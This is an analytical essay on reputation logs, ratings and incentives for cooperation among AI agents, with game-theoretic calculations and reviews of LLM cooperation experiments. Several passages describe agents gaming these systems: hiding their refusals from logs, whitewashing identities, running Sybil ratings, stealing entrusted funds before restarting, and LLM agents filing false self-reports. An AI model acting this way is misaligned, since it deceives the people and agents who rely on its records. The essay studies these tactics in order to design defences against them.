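Missing entries are more harmful if agents can choose which to leave out. Acts missed at random don't weaken the incentive to help in Kim and Murase's model, but an agent that writes its own entries can record every act of help and hide its refusals. If its next act of help restores its reputation, the basic condition applies, with q replaced by the share of refusals that reach the log. With b = 3 and c = 1, that share has to exceed a third.

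Certificate Transparency largely avoids this problem because browsers reject unlogged certificates, so even a dishonest authority needs the entry. But an agent that refuses to help has no reason to record its refusal, so somebody else has to. If the recipient can do so alone, it can invent refusals by its rivals, but if both parties have to sign, the agent that refused can block the entry. Agents can also deal with one another outside the log, like the hypocrites who help only in public.

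Readers of a complete and accurate log can still disagree about an agent's reputation if they use different assessment rules. For example, an agent that helps a bad recipient earns a good reputation under simple standing but a bad one under stern judging.

How much a reader has to read also depends on the rule, because a reader who has only a list of acts must trace reputations back from one recipient to the next. Under simple standing, the reader can stop at the first act of help, because helping always earns a good reputation. If nine acts in ten are help, this takes an average of about 1.1 entries. Under stern judging, a donor who helps gets the same reputation as the recipient, and one who refuses gets the opposite. The reader therefore has to trace the chain back to the beginning of the log, and misreading a single act reverses the verdict. Readers can avoid this tracing by keeping a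 running list of reputations, but then they have to process every entry.

### When only some agents use the log

Suppose that a share a of agents judge others from the log and hold identical opinions, while the rest judge alone. The following illustration makes several assumptions:

- The community is large, and every agent is a discriminator that uses stern judging and judges others by their last act.
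- The log is complete, and errors are rare enough to ignore.
- Agents that judge alone have independent opinions, half of them good, as stern judging produces in the long run.

Under stern judging, an observer approves of a discriminator when the two agree about the recipient. Readers of the log always agree with one another, and they agree with the other agents half of the time. They therefore see a + (1 − a)/2, or (1 + a)/2, of all agents as good. Agents that judge alone see half as good. Because each donor helps the recipients it sees as good, the cooperation rate is

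a(1 + a)/2 + (1 − a)/2 = (1 + a²)/2.

With b = 3 and c = 1, the results are as follows.

| Share using the log | Agents that readers see as good | Cooperation rate | Reader's payoff | Payoff of an agent that judges alone | Rare defector's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **25%** | 62.5% | 53.1% | 1.25 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| **50%** | 75% | 62.5% | 1.50 | 1.00 | 1.13 |
| **75%** | 87.5% | 78.1% | 1.75 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
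| **90%** | 95% | 90.5% | 1.90 | 1.00 | 0.29 |

When half of the agents use the log, the community gets only a quarter of the possible improvement, because the log guarantees agreement only if both the donor and the observer use it. The payoffs imply that agents that use the log do better than defectors if a > c/b, where a is the share of agents that use it. This is the basic condition, q > c/b, with a in place of q. Agents that judge alone do better than defectors only if a² > c/b, which here requires about 58% of agents to use the log.

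An agent that reads the log earns a(b − c)/2 more than one that judges alone. If half of the community uses the log, reading it is worthwhile when it costs less than 0.5 per round. As with a published verdict, the first user gains nothing, so an organisation may need to require its agents to use the log from the start.

### Logs proposed and built for AI agents

Most proposals for logging AI agents' actions are meant to help people investigate failures, not to help agents decide whom to help. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that authorised parties be able to reconstruct an agent's decisions and actions. When agents from several organisations work together, it makes whoever runs the coordinating software responsible for keeping their records coherent.

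In their report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues write that each organisation can log its own agents, but after a failure nobody may be able to join the records together. They recommend a shared system for identifying agents, a tamper-evident log that all participants can trust, and signed records from each participant. The organisations must agree to these measures. The open internet may have no authority that can issue identities to every agent, so readers of the log cannot always tell whose act an entry describes.

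Indirect reciprocity needs a log in which agents can look up the past acts of other organisations' agents, but the technical designs mostly cover a single organisation's records. NovaFabric's design has a separate Merkle tree for each customer and adds timestamps from a trusted service. Mandato periodically seals batches of entries so that an auditor can check them without trusting the operator. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) measures the performance of RuntimeGuard-AI V2, a working log of decisions about what an agent may do. The paper describes the log as a local evidence mechanism because it has no public service, no witnesses and no means of comparing copies.

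*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes that agents delegating tasks record each result in a permanent ledger, including whether the other agent succeeded, met its deadline and kept to its constraints. An agent could improve its record by accepting only easy tasks, so the paper also suggests signed credentials for particular skills. An agent that passes part of a task to another would monitor that agent and send a signed report to the original client.

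Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *AgentReputation*, similarly propose separate records for each type of work, which also show how rigorously the results were checked. They compare an agent that has completed 500 debugging tasks with one that has completed 50 debugging tasks and 30 expert-reviewed security audits. A single overall score would favour the first agent even for a security audit. They also warn that an operator can selectively delete entries from a signed log, so they would store hashes on a blockchain, which no single participant controls. Like the ledger of Tomašev and colleagues, their system is an untested proposal.

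Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, built and tested a system called Cairn. Before using a tool, a data source or another agent, an agent can look up how others rated it. Afterwards it can submit its own rating from 0 to 1, with written reasons. Cairn stores the ratings in an append-only log. The log is an ordinary database table, not a Merkle tree, so users depend on the operator to keep it intact. The entries are opinions of an interaction rather than direct records of what happened.

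In simulations where most raters were honest, Cairn's scores closely matched how often agents succeeded. But the scores depended on agents continuing to deal with others who were badly rated. Cairn identified persistent liars perfectly when agents chose partners at random, but detection almost completely failed (an F1 score of 0.07, where 1 is perfect) when agents avoided everyone with a low or uncertain score, because nobody gathered new evidence about them.

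Warnings can also be hard to find. Chard and colleagues took 894 tasks from Cairn's records and tested whether a search based on the task would return the tool or data source the agent had used. The tool or source appeared among the first five results 72% of the time if its ratings were mostly good or mixed, but only 34% if they were mostly bad.

They also had a language model rate three comments by each of 5,000 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The ratings barely correlated with the votes the agents had received. A second model's ratings broadly agreed with the first's, so popularity there appears to be a poor guide to quality. These tests measure how well Cairn distinguishes between agents, but not whether its records make agents help one another more.

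### Privacy

A shared log can reveal who deals with whom. In Certificate Transparency, a browser can ask a log for an inclusion proof, which shows that a website's certificate is in the log, but the request tells the log's operator which website the user is visiting. Similarly, Dan's agent would reveal its plans by looking up Eve's agent. For certificates, the website can avoid this by supplying the proof itself. That works less well for reputations, because Eve's agent could supply proofs for only the good entries about it, and those proofs wouldn't show whether the log also contains bad ones.

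Mandato keeps sensitive details out of the log by storing only their hashes. The agent can disclose the details later, and an auditor can check them against the hashes. But if the log hides the recipient's identity, readers can judge only the act itself, as under image scoring, until somebody discloses who the recipient was.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. In principle, Dan's agent could use one to prove that the recipient it refused had a bad reputation, without naming the recipient. Chishti and colleagues point out that such proofs require extra computation, and that adding random noise to the data instead weakens the evidence.

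### When the model changes but the name stays the same

Eve can replace her agent's model or rewrite its instructions while keeping its name and record. Others may then no longer be able to predict the agent's behavior from the log, even though the log correctly records its past actions.

Cairn limits this problem by halving the weight of each rating every three days. Its formulas imply that if an agent with a long perfect record starts to receive only ratings of zero, at the same regular rate as before, the agent's score falls to the neutral value of 0.5 in three days. If ratings kept their full weight, the score of an agent with 100 perfect ratings would fall to 0.5 only after 100 ratings of zero. In Cairn's simulations, agents that behaved well at first and then turned bad were caught before the simulation ended in 95% of cases.

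Fading also affects agents that have not changed. With Cairn's default settings, an agent that received one perfect rating a day disappears from the recommendations after about six days without a new rating.

Entries could instead name the versions of the model and instructions the agent was using, so that readers could give less weight to entries from earlier versions. But a signature shows only which version the operator claimed to be running. An operator could also escape a bad record by announcing an update if readers ignored all entries from before the latest version.

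How much a change of model matters depends on what the record is for. Tomašev and colleagues use reputation to predict how reliably an agent will carry out a task, and a new model can make that prediction useless. In indirect reciprocity, a donor needs nothing from the recipient in future. Eve therefore still has a reason to make her agent help others, even if she expects to replace its model, as long as the record stays with her and she benefits from the help her agent receives.

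## Cheap identities and manufactured ratings

Eve can also keep her agent as it is and change its name. If new names are free, the agent can refuse everyone who asks for help and take a new name once it has a bad reputation. Economists call this whitewashing. The log still holds every refusal, but donors cannot connect those refusals with the new name. If the agent changes its name after every refusal, q, the probability that donors recognise it as a defector, falls to zero.

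### Why honest newcomers pay

Donors can discourage whitewashing by treating newcomers worse than established members. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, calculated how much this reduces payoffs. In their model, players meet at random and play a Prisoner's Dilemma equivalent to the two-sided donation game with b = 2 and c = 1. Everyone can see the full history of a partner's current name. After each round, a share α of the players leaves and newcomers replace them.

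If names are permanent, players can trust newcomers and defect only against those who broke the rules in the previous round, and cooperation is almost complete. But if players can change names freely, a defector comes back as a trusted newcomer.

Cooperation survives if newcomers "pay their dues", which means that they cooperate while established players sometimes defect against them. In a large population with few mistakes, established players have to do this with a probability of

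1/((1 − α)(2 − α)).

If a tenth of the players leave each round, this is 58%. A newcomer then expects to lose about 1.05 in dues and later gets half of that back by exploiting other newcomers. The net loss is about 5% of what full cooperation would earn, rising to 11% if a fifth of the players leave each round.

Friedman and Resnick prove that when the population is large and players occasionally make mistakes, no other equilibrium does much better than one in which established players take something from newcomers. Established players must earn enough more than newcomers to make a good reputation worth keeping. Letting them take from newcomers creates this difference with the least waste, because they gain part of what the newcomers lose. Starting newcomers on small transactions wastes more. Players could instead distrust newcomers only after a round in which somebody defected, but in a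 large population somebody defects by mistake in almost every round.

Nowak and Sigmund's finding that selection favours trusting strangers therefore depends on players being unable to change their names.

### What a good name is worth

Suppose that b = 3 and c = 1, and that Eve's agent has a good name. It earns 2 per round, and Eve expects to run it for another 20 rounds, so the name is worth 40 to her. A new name costs a fee F. For its first n rounds it has to help others without receiving help, so it earns −1 per round instead of 2. Starting again therefore costs

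F + 3n.

Suppose the agent can gain g by cheating once, after which Eve can either start again or quit. Honesty is the better choice only if g is smaller than both F + 3n and 40. The table compares refusing one request, which saves 1, with keeping a client's advance payment of 20.

| Rounds without help | Fee | Cost of starting again | Does refusing one request pay? | Does keeping the payment pay? |
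|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| **1** | 0 | 3 | No | Yes |
| **7** | 0 | 21 | No | No |
| **1** | 18 | 21 | No | No |

If Eve expects to stop after eight more rounds, the old name is worth only 16, so she does better to keep the 20 and quit, no matter how much a new name costs.

Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model this choice for AI agents that have no lasting identity. In their model, an agent attracts more business when its ratings are better and more evidence supports them. At any time it can steal a fraction of the money clients entrusted to it and restart from a worse position. A better reputation brings in more business, so the agent has more to lose by restarting but also more money to steal. Even if a new name is free, restarting can be expensive because the agent has to win back its clients. Reputation fails to keep agents honest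 when they can win clients back quickly.

### Ratings from invented customers

Eve can also run several identities at once and present them as independent. She can use these Sybil identities to praise her agent or criticise its rivals. Suppose 20 honest clients have given the agent an average rating of 30 out of 100. If the score is a simple average, 120 false ratings of 100 raise it to 90.

Giving more weight to highly rated raters doesn't solve the problem if the score depends only on the pattern of ratings. Eve can create a copy of every participant and have the copies rate one another exactly as the originals do. The copy of the most respected agent then gets the same score as the original. Traupman cites a proof that every symmetric reputation system, meaning one in which relabelling the participants doesn't change their scores, is open to Sybil attacks in theory.

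Some asymmetric reputation systems can resist fake identities, according to a result that *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) attributes to *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005). An asymmetric system can start from the participants someone already trusts. Dan might trust Cleo, who trusts Frank, and so on. Eve's copies can vouch for one another, but this doesn't affect Dan unless someone he can reach through such a chain trusts one of them.

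Flow-based systems also limit how much trust can pass along each link. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) gives an example in which two links, each with a capacity of 10, lead from honest agents to a dishonest one. At most 20 units of trust can reach the dishonest agent and all its Sybil identities together. The limit stays at 20 even if the dishonest agent creates more identities and gives the links between them a capacity of 1,000. It rises only if honest agents extend more trust to the group, so Eve can still gain by deceiving them, but not by inventing customers.

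### What the ERC-8004 registries contain

ERC-8004, a standard for registering and rating AI agents on public blockchains, has been live on Ethereum since January 2026. Anyone can register an agent, and any account can rate it except those of its owner and authorised operators. An owner can get around this rule by opening another account. Clients would use the ratings to choose which agents to hire, which is closer to partner choice than to indirect reciprocity. Donors who relied on such ratings would face the same problems.

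Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined the registrations and ratings on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Registered agents** | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| **Agents with a valid file that declares a service** | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| **Reviewers** | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| **Reviewers flagged as coordinated** | 73.6% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
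| **Ratings from flagged reviewers** | 37.3% | 95.7% | 94.7% |
| **Rated agents left with no ratings after their removal** | 15.5% | 72.3% | 89.4% |
| **Median cost of submitting a rating** | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Only about 7% of the 173,473 registered agents had a valid file declaring a service. The share that actually worked may be even lower, because the researchers could not observe most of the agents' tasks. Zhang and colleagues put the number of registrations at more than 550,000 by October 2026, but registrations are a poor measure of how many agents are active.

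Xiong and colleagues looked for coordinated reviewers by tracing the money that reviewers used to pay transaction fees. They identified the account that first funded each reviewer, then the account that first funded that account, and so on. They treated reviewers whose funding led back to the same account as a possible campaign.

Shared funding alone is weak evidence of coordination, since many unrelated people may withdraw their first funds from the same exchange. Xiong and colleagues excluded smart contracts as funders, but they don't describe excluding the ordinary accounts from which exchanges pay customers. A platform may also fund accounts for users who then act independently. The test can also miss campaigns, since an attacker can fund each account from a different source. The flagged shares therefore estimate how many reviewers have a common source of funds, not how many are fake.

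In some cases, the reviewers' behaviour is stronger evidence. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with the same funder submitted about three quarters of all ratings, and most of their scores were exactly 70. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts through a smart contract. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the accounts did nothing afterwards. The main test could have missed this group because it excludes smart contracts as funders.

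Among agents that also had other ratings, the flagged ratings raised the median agent's score by 7 points on Ethereum but lowered it by about 10 on BNB Smart Chain and 9 on Base. Some of these ratings may come from automated testing or from attempts to make the registry look busy.

Whoever submitted these ratings, manipulation is cheap. The registry's built-in summary is an average, and a rating can be almost any number, so a single one can move an agent's score from m to any target τ. If the agent already has n ratings, the required rating is

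(n + 1)τ − nm.

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would reduce its score to zero. Limiting ratings to a scale from 0 to 100 would help, but about 1,550 ratings of zero would still halve the agent's score. Those ratings would cost about $4 in total at the median price on Base.

The standard warns against averaging everyone's ratings and leaves users to decide which reviewers to count. But that decision depends on systems for rating reviewers, which Xiong and colleagues found did not yet exist. The ratings are also hard to compare, because some reviewers score out of 5, others score out of 100, and some enter an agent's revenue in dollars.

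### Requiring a verified transaction

Xiong and colleagues recommend that each rating refer to a payment or task that the registry can check. Reviewers can already attach a proof of payment, but nobody verifies it. On each blockchain, at least 95% of the ratings that the researchers could classify had neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, ratings with a claimed proof were about as likely to come from flagged reviewers as ratings without one. Only 6% of reviewers there had ever made the kind of payment that agents use.

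Ratings are difficult to verify because payments often pass through shared accounts. Of 669 ratings on Base that included a payment identifier, 668 led to the same escrow account, which holds clients' money until a job is finished. The transfers did not show which agent each client had paid.

Even a genuine payment doesn't show that the buyer and seller are independent. If Eve buys from her own agent, she gets the money back and loses only the fees. Without verification, the 120 false ratings from the earlier example would cost her about 32 cents on Base. If each had to follow a $10 sale with a 5% platform fee, they would cost $60, which could still be worthwhile if the agent handles large payments. Requiring a payment also prevents people who received help for free from leaving ratings, although indirect reciprocity depends on reports of that kind of help.

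### Fees and deposits

An entry fee makes whitewashing expensive without requiring anyone to decide who cheated. If the system shares the fees among its members, people who stay for an average time get their money back. But people who expect to leave early would lose money, so they may not join.

Friedman and Resnick also consider nonrefundable fees. In their example, money matters a hundred times less to wealthy players than to poor ones. If a tenth of the players leave each round, the paper's formulas imply that the fee must exceed 100 to stop wealthy players from cheating, and that poor players gain at most 10 from taking part. A fee that high would therefore keep poor players out.

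A deposit that an agent forfeits for cheating can also deter it from cheating just before it quits. In the earlier example, a deposit of slightly more than 20 would stop Eve's agent from keeping the client's payment even in its last round. But somebody has to judge the dispute, and the deposit also costs honest agents money. If tying up money costs 1% per round, the agent loses 0.2 per round, a tenth of its earnings. A 1% risk per round of losing the deposit through a mistaken verdict costs another 0.2 on average. The deposit must also cover everything the agent could take before anyone complains, so an agent that could take five such payments at once would need a deposit of more than 100.

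Gatta and colleagues similarly find that a deposit reduces the temptation to cheat but makes honest work more expensive, so it can also change how much effort an honest agent makes.

### Names that belong to a person or firm

Friedman and Resnick propose "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers. An intermediary checks each person's identity and issues them one identifier for each community. It signs the identifier without seeing it, so it knows who has one but not which one they use. People can still join under ordinary names, but others refuse to cooperate with anyone who does. Honest newcomers with an identifier then don't have to accept poor treatment at first, because nobody can replace an identifier after cheating.

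For AI agents, the identifier would have to belong to the person or firm responsible for them. Otherwise one firm could run a thousand agents and have them rate one another as though they were independent. A shared identifier would also let outsiders sue the firm or exclude all its agents, so the firm would have more to lose than one agent's reputation. But this requires an intermediary that can tell whether two applicants are the same party, which is difficult if firms can set up subsidiaries cheaply. It also excludes people who cannot prove who they are and makes a mistaken bad reputation harder to escape.

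### Limiting what a cheat can take

Clients can also limit what they entrust to an agent. If starting again costs Eve 3, her agent gains nothing by cheating as long as it never holds more than 3 in clients' money. Each client can limit their own payment, but clients need to coordinate to limit the total the agent holds.

AgentValve does this by treating the capacity of each trust link as a sum of money. A payment goes ahead only if the paths from client to provider have enough unused capacity, and it reserves that capacity until the client reports on the result. A good or neutral report releases the capacity, while a bad one uses it up permanently. In the example with two links of 10, honest clients can never have more than 20 at risk with the dishonest agent and its Sybil identities. The limit held in tests with up to 10,000 Sybil identities, and approving a typical payment cost between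 $0.04 and $0.21.

Dishonest clients could try to block honest providers by paying them and then submitting bad reports. To get the capacity to do this, they must first pay honest agents and report favourably on them. If paths have at most five links, each dollar they spend in this way can destroy at most four dollars of capacity between honest agents.

These guarantees depend on a set of trusted starting agents being honest and on honest clients reporting before a deadline. New providers, even honest ones, also have to pay one of the starting agents for their first link.

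## Reputation experiments with language-model and learning agents

Shared logs, ratings and deposits can sustain cooperation only if agents consider reputations when deciding whom to help. To test whether language models do this, researchers have described a helping game in a prompt and asked each agent for a decision every round. The most informative experiments change only what agents can learn about one another.

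### Agents that inherit advice

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, ran a donation game with three models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o. Each population had 12 agents, all using the same model. Each agent started with 10 units, and a recipient got twice what the donor gave up. The game lasted 12 rounds, but the agents didn't know its length. No two agents met twice.

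Donors saw up to three past donations. The first was the share of resources that the recipient had last given away, the second was the share that the recipient's partner in that round had given in the round before, and the third went back one more step in the same way. After the game, the six richest agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own. This continued for ten generations, with five runs per model.

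Only the Claude populations became more cooperative on average. Cooperation fell in all five GPT-4o runs, and in some Gemini runs it rose before collapsing. Even the Claude populations succeeded in only three of five runs. In those three, the first generation gave away 50% to 54% of its resources on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the two that failed. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation has to start above a threshold, as it does in the basic theory, but five runs are too few to establish this.

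When donors saw one past donation instead of three, cooperation rose less with Claude and not at all with Gemini. But no condition hid the past entirely, so the experiment cannot show how much of the increase depended on reputation. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read. A tendency to write generous strategies could therefore raise donations even without selection. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) addresses this problem in a different game by including a neutral condition without selection.

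The agents don't seem to have learned from the longer history to excuse justified refusals either. One Claude agent from the tenth generation gave 62% in the first round. After that, it averaged the three donations it could see, with weights of 76%, 19% and 5% from newest to oldest, and added 19 percentage points, up to a maximum of 89%. If a recipient gave 30% last time and the oldest donation was 50%, he would receive 46% when his partner had given 10%, and 61% when his partner had given 90%. Simple standing would favour the recipient whose partner had given 10%, because he was stingy towards a stingy partner.

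### Public gossip between selfish agents

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, compared agents with and without gossip. In their system, ALIGN, the recipient posts a public message reporting what the donor did, choosing one of five tones from praise to harsh criticism. Later donors can read all the messages. The prompt describes each agent as rational, far-sighted and interested only in its own payoff.

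In the main test, nine agents played 36 encounters with b = 5 and c = 1. No pair met twice, so each agent was a donor only four times. The agents believed the game would continue indefinitely. Zhu and colleagues ran each condition five times. They also replaced the messages with a public signal of 0 or 1, with or without telling agents that 1 meant approval. In another version, donors could add their own reports, true or false. The table gives the share of donors who helped.

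| Model | No gossip | Signal, meaning not given | Signal, meaning given | Messages | Messages and donors' own reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode** | 0% | 87% | 100% | 94% | 73% |
| **DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode** | 0% | 82% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **GPT-4o Mini** | 36% | 99% | 100% | 99% | 92% |
| **o4-mini** | 0% | 20% | 99% | 98% | 94% |
| **LLaMA 4 Maverick** | 0% | 10% | 81% | 94% | 15% |
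| **Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite** | 8% | 26% | 47% | 60% | 71% |
| **Kimi-K2-Instruct** | 0% | 3% | 56% | 73% | 22% |
| **Qwen3-235B-Instruct** | 0% | 19% | 36% | 69% | 0% |
| **Average** | 6% | 43% | 77% | 86% | 58% |

Gossip clearly made a difference, since six of the eight models never helped without it. The advantage of messages over a signal with an agreed meaning is much less certain. Four models cooperated noticeably more with messages, but none of these differences is larger than about 1.2 standard errors. Agreement about the signal's meaning mattered more. Without that agreement, o4-mini's cooperation fell from 99% to 20%.

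Zhu and colleagues conclude that ALIGN still promotes cooperation when donors can lie about themselves. It did so with five models, but the other three lost most or all of their cooperation. LLaMA agents helped 15% of the time and reported their actions truthfully at the same rate. Recipients could still contradict a false report, but agents reading the two accounts then had to decide whom to believe.

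Two further tests added hostile agents. In one, a single agent always refused to help and never sent messages, and the others gradually stopped helping it. In the other, two defectors praised each other and falsely criticised everyone else, but with most models the regular agents still earned more than they did. The first test is easier than it looks, because the silent agent never reported the donors who refused it, so their justified refusals did not affect their reputations.

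### What the proof leaves open

Zhu and colleagues also prove that gossip can sustain cooperation in equilibrium. In their proof, donors help anyone whom nobody has reported for refusing, and recipients report truthfully. An agent takes turns as donor and recipient, so always helping is worth

−c + γb − γ²c + … = (γb − c)/(1 − γ²),

where γ is again the weight on the next round. This is positive if γ > c/b. With b = 5, c = 1 and γ = 0.99, it comes to about 198, compared with nothing for a donor who refuses and loses all future help.

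In the proof, recipients' payoffs do not depend on what they report, so they do equally well by lying or being honest, and they would stay silent if reporting lowered their payoff at all. The experiment avoids this silence because sending a message does not lower their payoff and the prompt requires them to send one.

The strategy in the proof also has the same flaw as image scoring. A donor is supposed to refuse a recipient who has been reported, but the recipient will then truthfully report the refusal, and everyone will refuse the donor from then on. The donor would do better to lose 1 by helping and keep a reputation worth far more. The proof doesn't check this case. Excusing refusals to help people with bad reports, as simple standing does, would fix the strategy, since the public log shows who had been reported.

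### Agents that can drop a partner

In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave agents more control over whom they met. In their system, RepuNet, each agent describes and scores the others after meeting them, hears gossip, and decides which connections to keep. Twenty agents, all using GPT-4o Mini, played three games five times each: a Prisoner's Dilemma, a voluntary energy-saving programme and an investment game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the prompts described ten agents as selfish and ten as altruistic.

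| Condition | Prisoner's Dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reputation and gossip** | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| **Reputation only** | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| **Gossip only** | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| **Neither** | 9% | 19% | 17% |

In RepuNet, gossip raised cooperation over the last five rounds by only two to four percentage points when agents already kept reputations. One likely reason is that agents could learn from their own encounters and avoid those who had treated them badly. RepuNet therefore mainly tests partner choice, with some direct reciprocity because the same agents could meet again. About 90% of the gossip in the energy-saving game was positive, so agents rarely received warnings about others.

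The result held for more than one model. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation with Qwen3 plus was 95% with the full system and 10% without it, and with Gemini 2.5 Flash it was 95% and 25%. But the design doesn't show whether reputation would work among agents whose prompts are all selfish, which Zhu and colleagues set out to test.

### Reputation against contracts and mediators

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared reputation with other mechanisms for sustaining cooperation. Six models played four social dilemmas against one another in every combination. Without any mechanism, all the models defected throughout. In the reputation condition, agents met new partners each round and could see each partner's past interactions and those of that partner's earlier partners. Other conditions let agents play the same partner repeatedly, delegate the decision to a mediator, or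 sign a contract that required payments for certain actions.

All four mechanisms can support cooperation in theory, but contracts and mediators were the most effective in practice. The study's Prisoner's Dilemma suggests why. Both players earn 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector earns 3 and the other player earns nothing. A contract could require a lone defector to pay the other player 1.5. Cooperating would then earn 2 instead of 1.5 against a cooperator, and 1.5 instead of 1 against a defector, so neither player would have to predict what the other will do.

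A mediator can offer similar protection by cooperating only if both players delegate to it, and defecting otherwise. Reputation doesn't guarantee this protection, because an agent that helps gains only if later partners read the record, interpret it as expected and reward the help. In a mixed population, other models may not reason as the agent does.

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated populations in which the more successful models became more common. This selection increased cooperation when a mechanism was in place. The agents usually gave self-interest as at least part of the reason for their decisions, so they may have cooperated because the mechanisms made cooperation worthwhile.

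### Why the results differ

The four studies tested different forms of reputation under different conditions.

| | Agents | What agents could learn | Choice of partner | Benefit from giving up 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Vallinder and Hughes** | 12, same model | A chain of up to three donations | No | 2 |
| **Zhu and colleagues** | 9, same model | Messages from past recipients | No | 5 |
| **Ren and colleagues** | 20, same model, different personalities | Own experience and gossip | Yes | Depends on the partner's action |
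| **Tewolde and colleagues** | Six models, mixed | Partners' past interactions | No | 2 |

The size of the benefit could explain part of the difference, because the threshold in the basic condition, c/b, is 1/5 in ALIGN's donation game and 1/2 in CoopEval's Prisoner's Dilemma. However, Vallinder and Hughes found the same broad differences between models when they changed the multiplier from 2 to 1.5 or 3.

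Prompts and rules can affect cooperation more than the choice of model. GPT-4o Mini cooperated 9% of the time without gossip or reputation in the Prisoner's Dilemma of Ren and colleagues, but 91% of the time without gossip in a five-agent Prisoner's Dilemma run by Zhu and colleagues. Zhu's agents each played only four encounters, always with a new partner. Ren's agents had more time to retaliate, half of them had selfish personalities, and cheating a cooperator brought a larger gain relative to the payoff from mutual cooperation. A cooperation rate is therefore hard to interpret without the comparison condition from the same experiment.

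### Incentives, habit or recall

Language models might cooperate because they work out that it benefits them, because their training has made them generally helpful, or because they learned the accepted answer from texts about these games. Changing the incentives while keeping the wording nearly the same can distinguish the first explanation from the second. Zhu and colleagues did this by changing γ and by announcing that the game would end after 36 rounds. If everyone knows when a game will end, a selfish agent refuses to help in the last round, then has no reason to help in the round before, and so on back to the start. A selfish agent also has no reason to help at γ = 0.1, because helping benefits it only if γ exceeds c/b = 0.2. The figures below are for agents with gossip.

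| Model | Known end | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode** | 0% | 27% | 90% | 94% |
| **DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode** | 0% | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| **GPT-4o Mini** | 96% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| **o4-mini** | 2% | 1% | 97% | 98% |
| **LLaMA 4 Maverick** | 54% | 24% | 1% | 94% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite** | 0% | 50% | 62% | 60% |
| **Kimi-K2-Instruct** | 0% | 52% | 65% | 73% |
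| **Qwen3-235B-Instruct** | 0% | 4% | 36% | 69% |

GPT-4o Mini helps whether or not helping benefits it, which looks like habit. Both o4-mini and the reasoning version of DeepSeek help only when it benefits them. DeepSeek's reasoning mode follows the incentives more closely than its other mode, and this comparison is especially useful because the underlying model is the same.

Recall is harder to rule out. The prompts name the donation game and the prisoner's dilemma, and those used for these results also explain how to find an equilibrium, including by reasoning backwards from a known end. Kimi never helped when the end was known but helped about half of the time at γ = 0.1, although helping lowered its own payoff in both cases. An agent that calculated its payoffs would have refused in both, whereas one that recognised a textbook case or followed the prompt's hint would have refused only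 when the end was known.

Without the explanation of equilibria, cooperation stayed at 100% for DeepSeek's reasoning mode, rose to 100% for o4-mini, and fell from 73% to 46% for Kimi. The two stronger models therefore didn't need the explanation, but they may have learned the theory in training. DeepSeek made at least one correct calculation, putting the value of cooperating at about 2 when γ = 0.5, which matches the formula. However, a model's stated reasons may not be what caused its decision.

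A better test of recall would disguise the game in an unfamiliar story and compare γ = 0.15 with γ = 0.25, which look similar even though helping is worthwhile only at 0.25. Overall cooperation rates cannot reveal which assessment rule the model applies. To find out, researchers could show donors invented histories that differ in a single respect, such as whether the recipient had refused to help a generous agent or a selfish one.

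Using 0 and 1 as signals already tests one kind of prior knowledge. Agents that understand praise and criticism don't have to develop a shared code, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that gossip may succeed partly because of social assumptions the models learned in training. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* goes further by withholding the market's rules from agents, so they cannot plan a strategy around them.

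### Agents that learn by trial and error

Reinforcement-learning agents start without language or any knowledge of the literature. They try actions and repeat those that bring more reward, so if they learn to cooperate based on reputation, they can't be recalling the idea or acting from a habit of helpfulness. This cooperation is hard for them to learn because a good reputation brings no benefit until other agents respond to it.

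Under image scoring, let a be the difference between how often donors help recipients they know to be good and how often they help those they know to be bad. If donors know the recipient's reputation with probability q, an agent learns to help only if

γabq > c.

*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* fixes *a* at 1, but agents that start by acting at random help good and bad recipients equally often, so *a* is zero on average and refusing is the better choice at first. With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, helping becomes the better choice only once *a* reaches the following values.

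| Probability q of seeing a reputation | Minimum a if γ = 0.9 | Minimum a if γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| **0.75** | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| **0.5** | 0.74 | Impossible |
| **0.3** | Impossible | Impossible |

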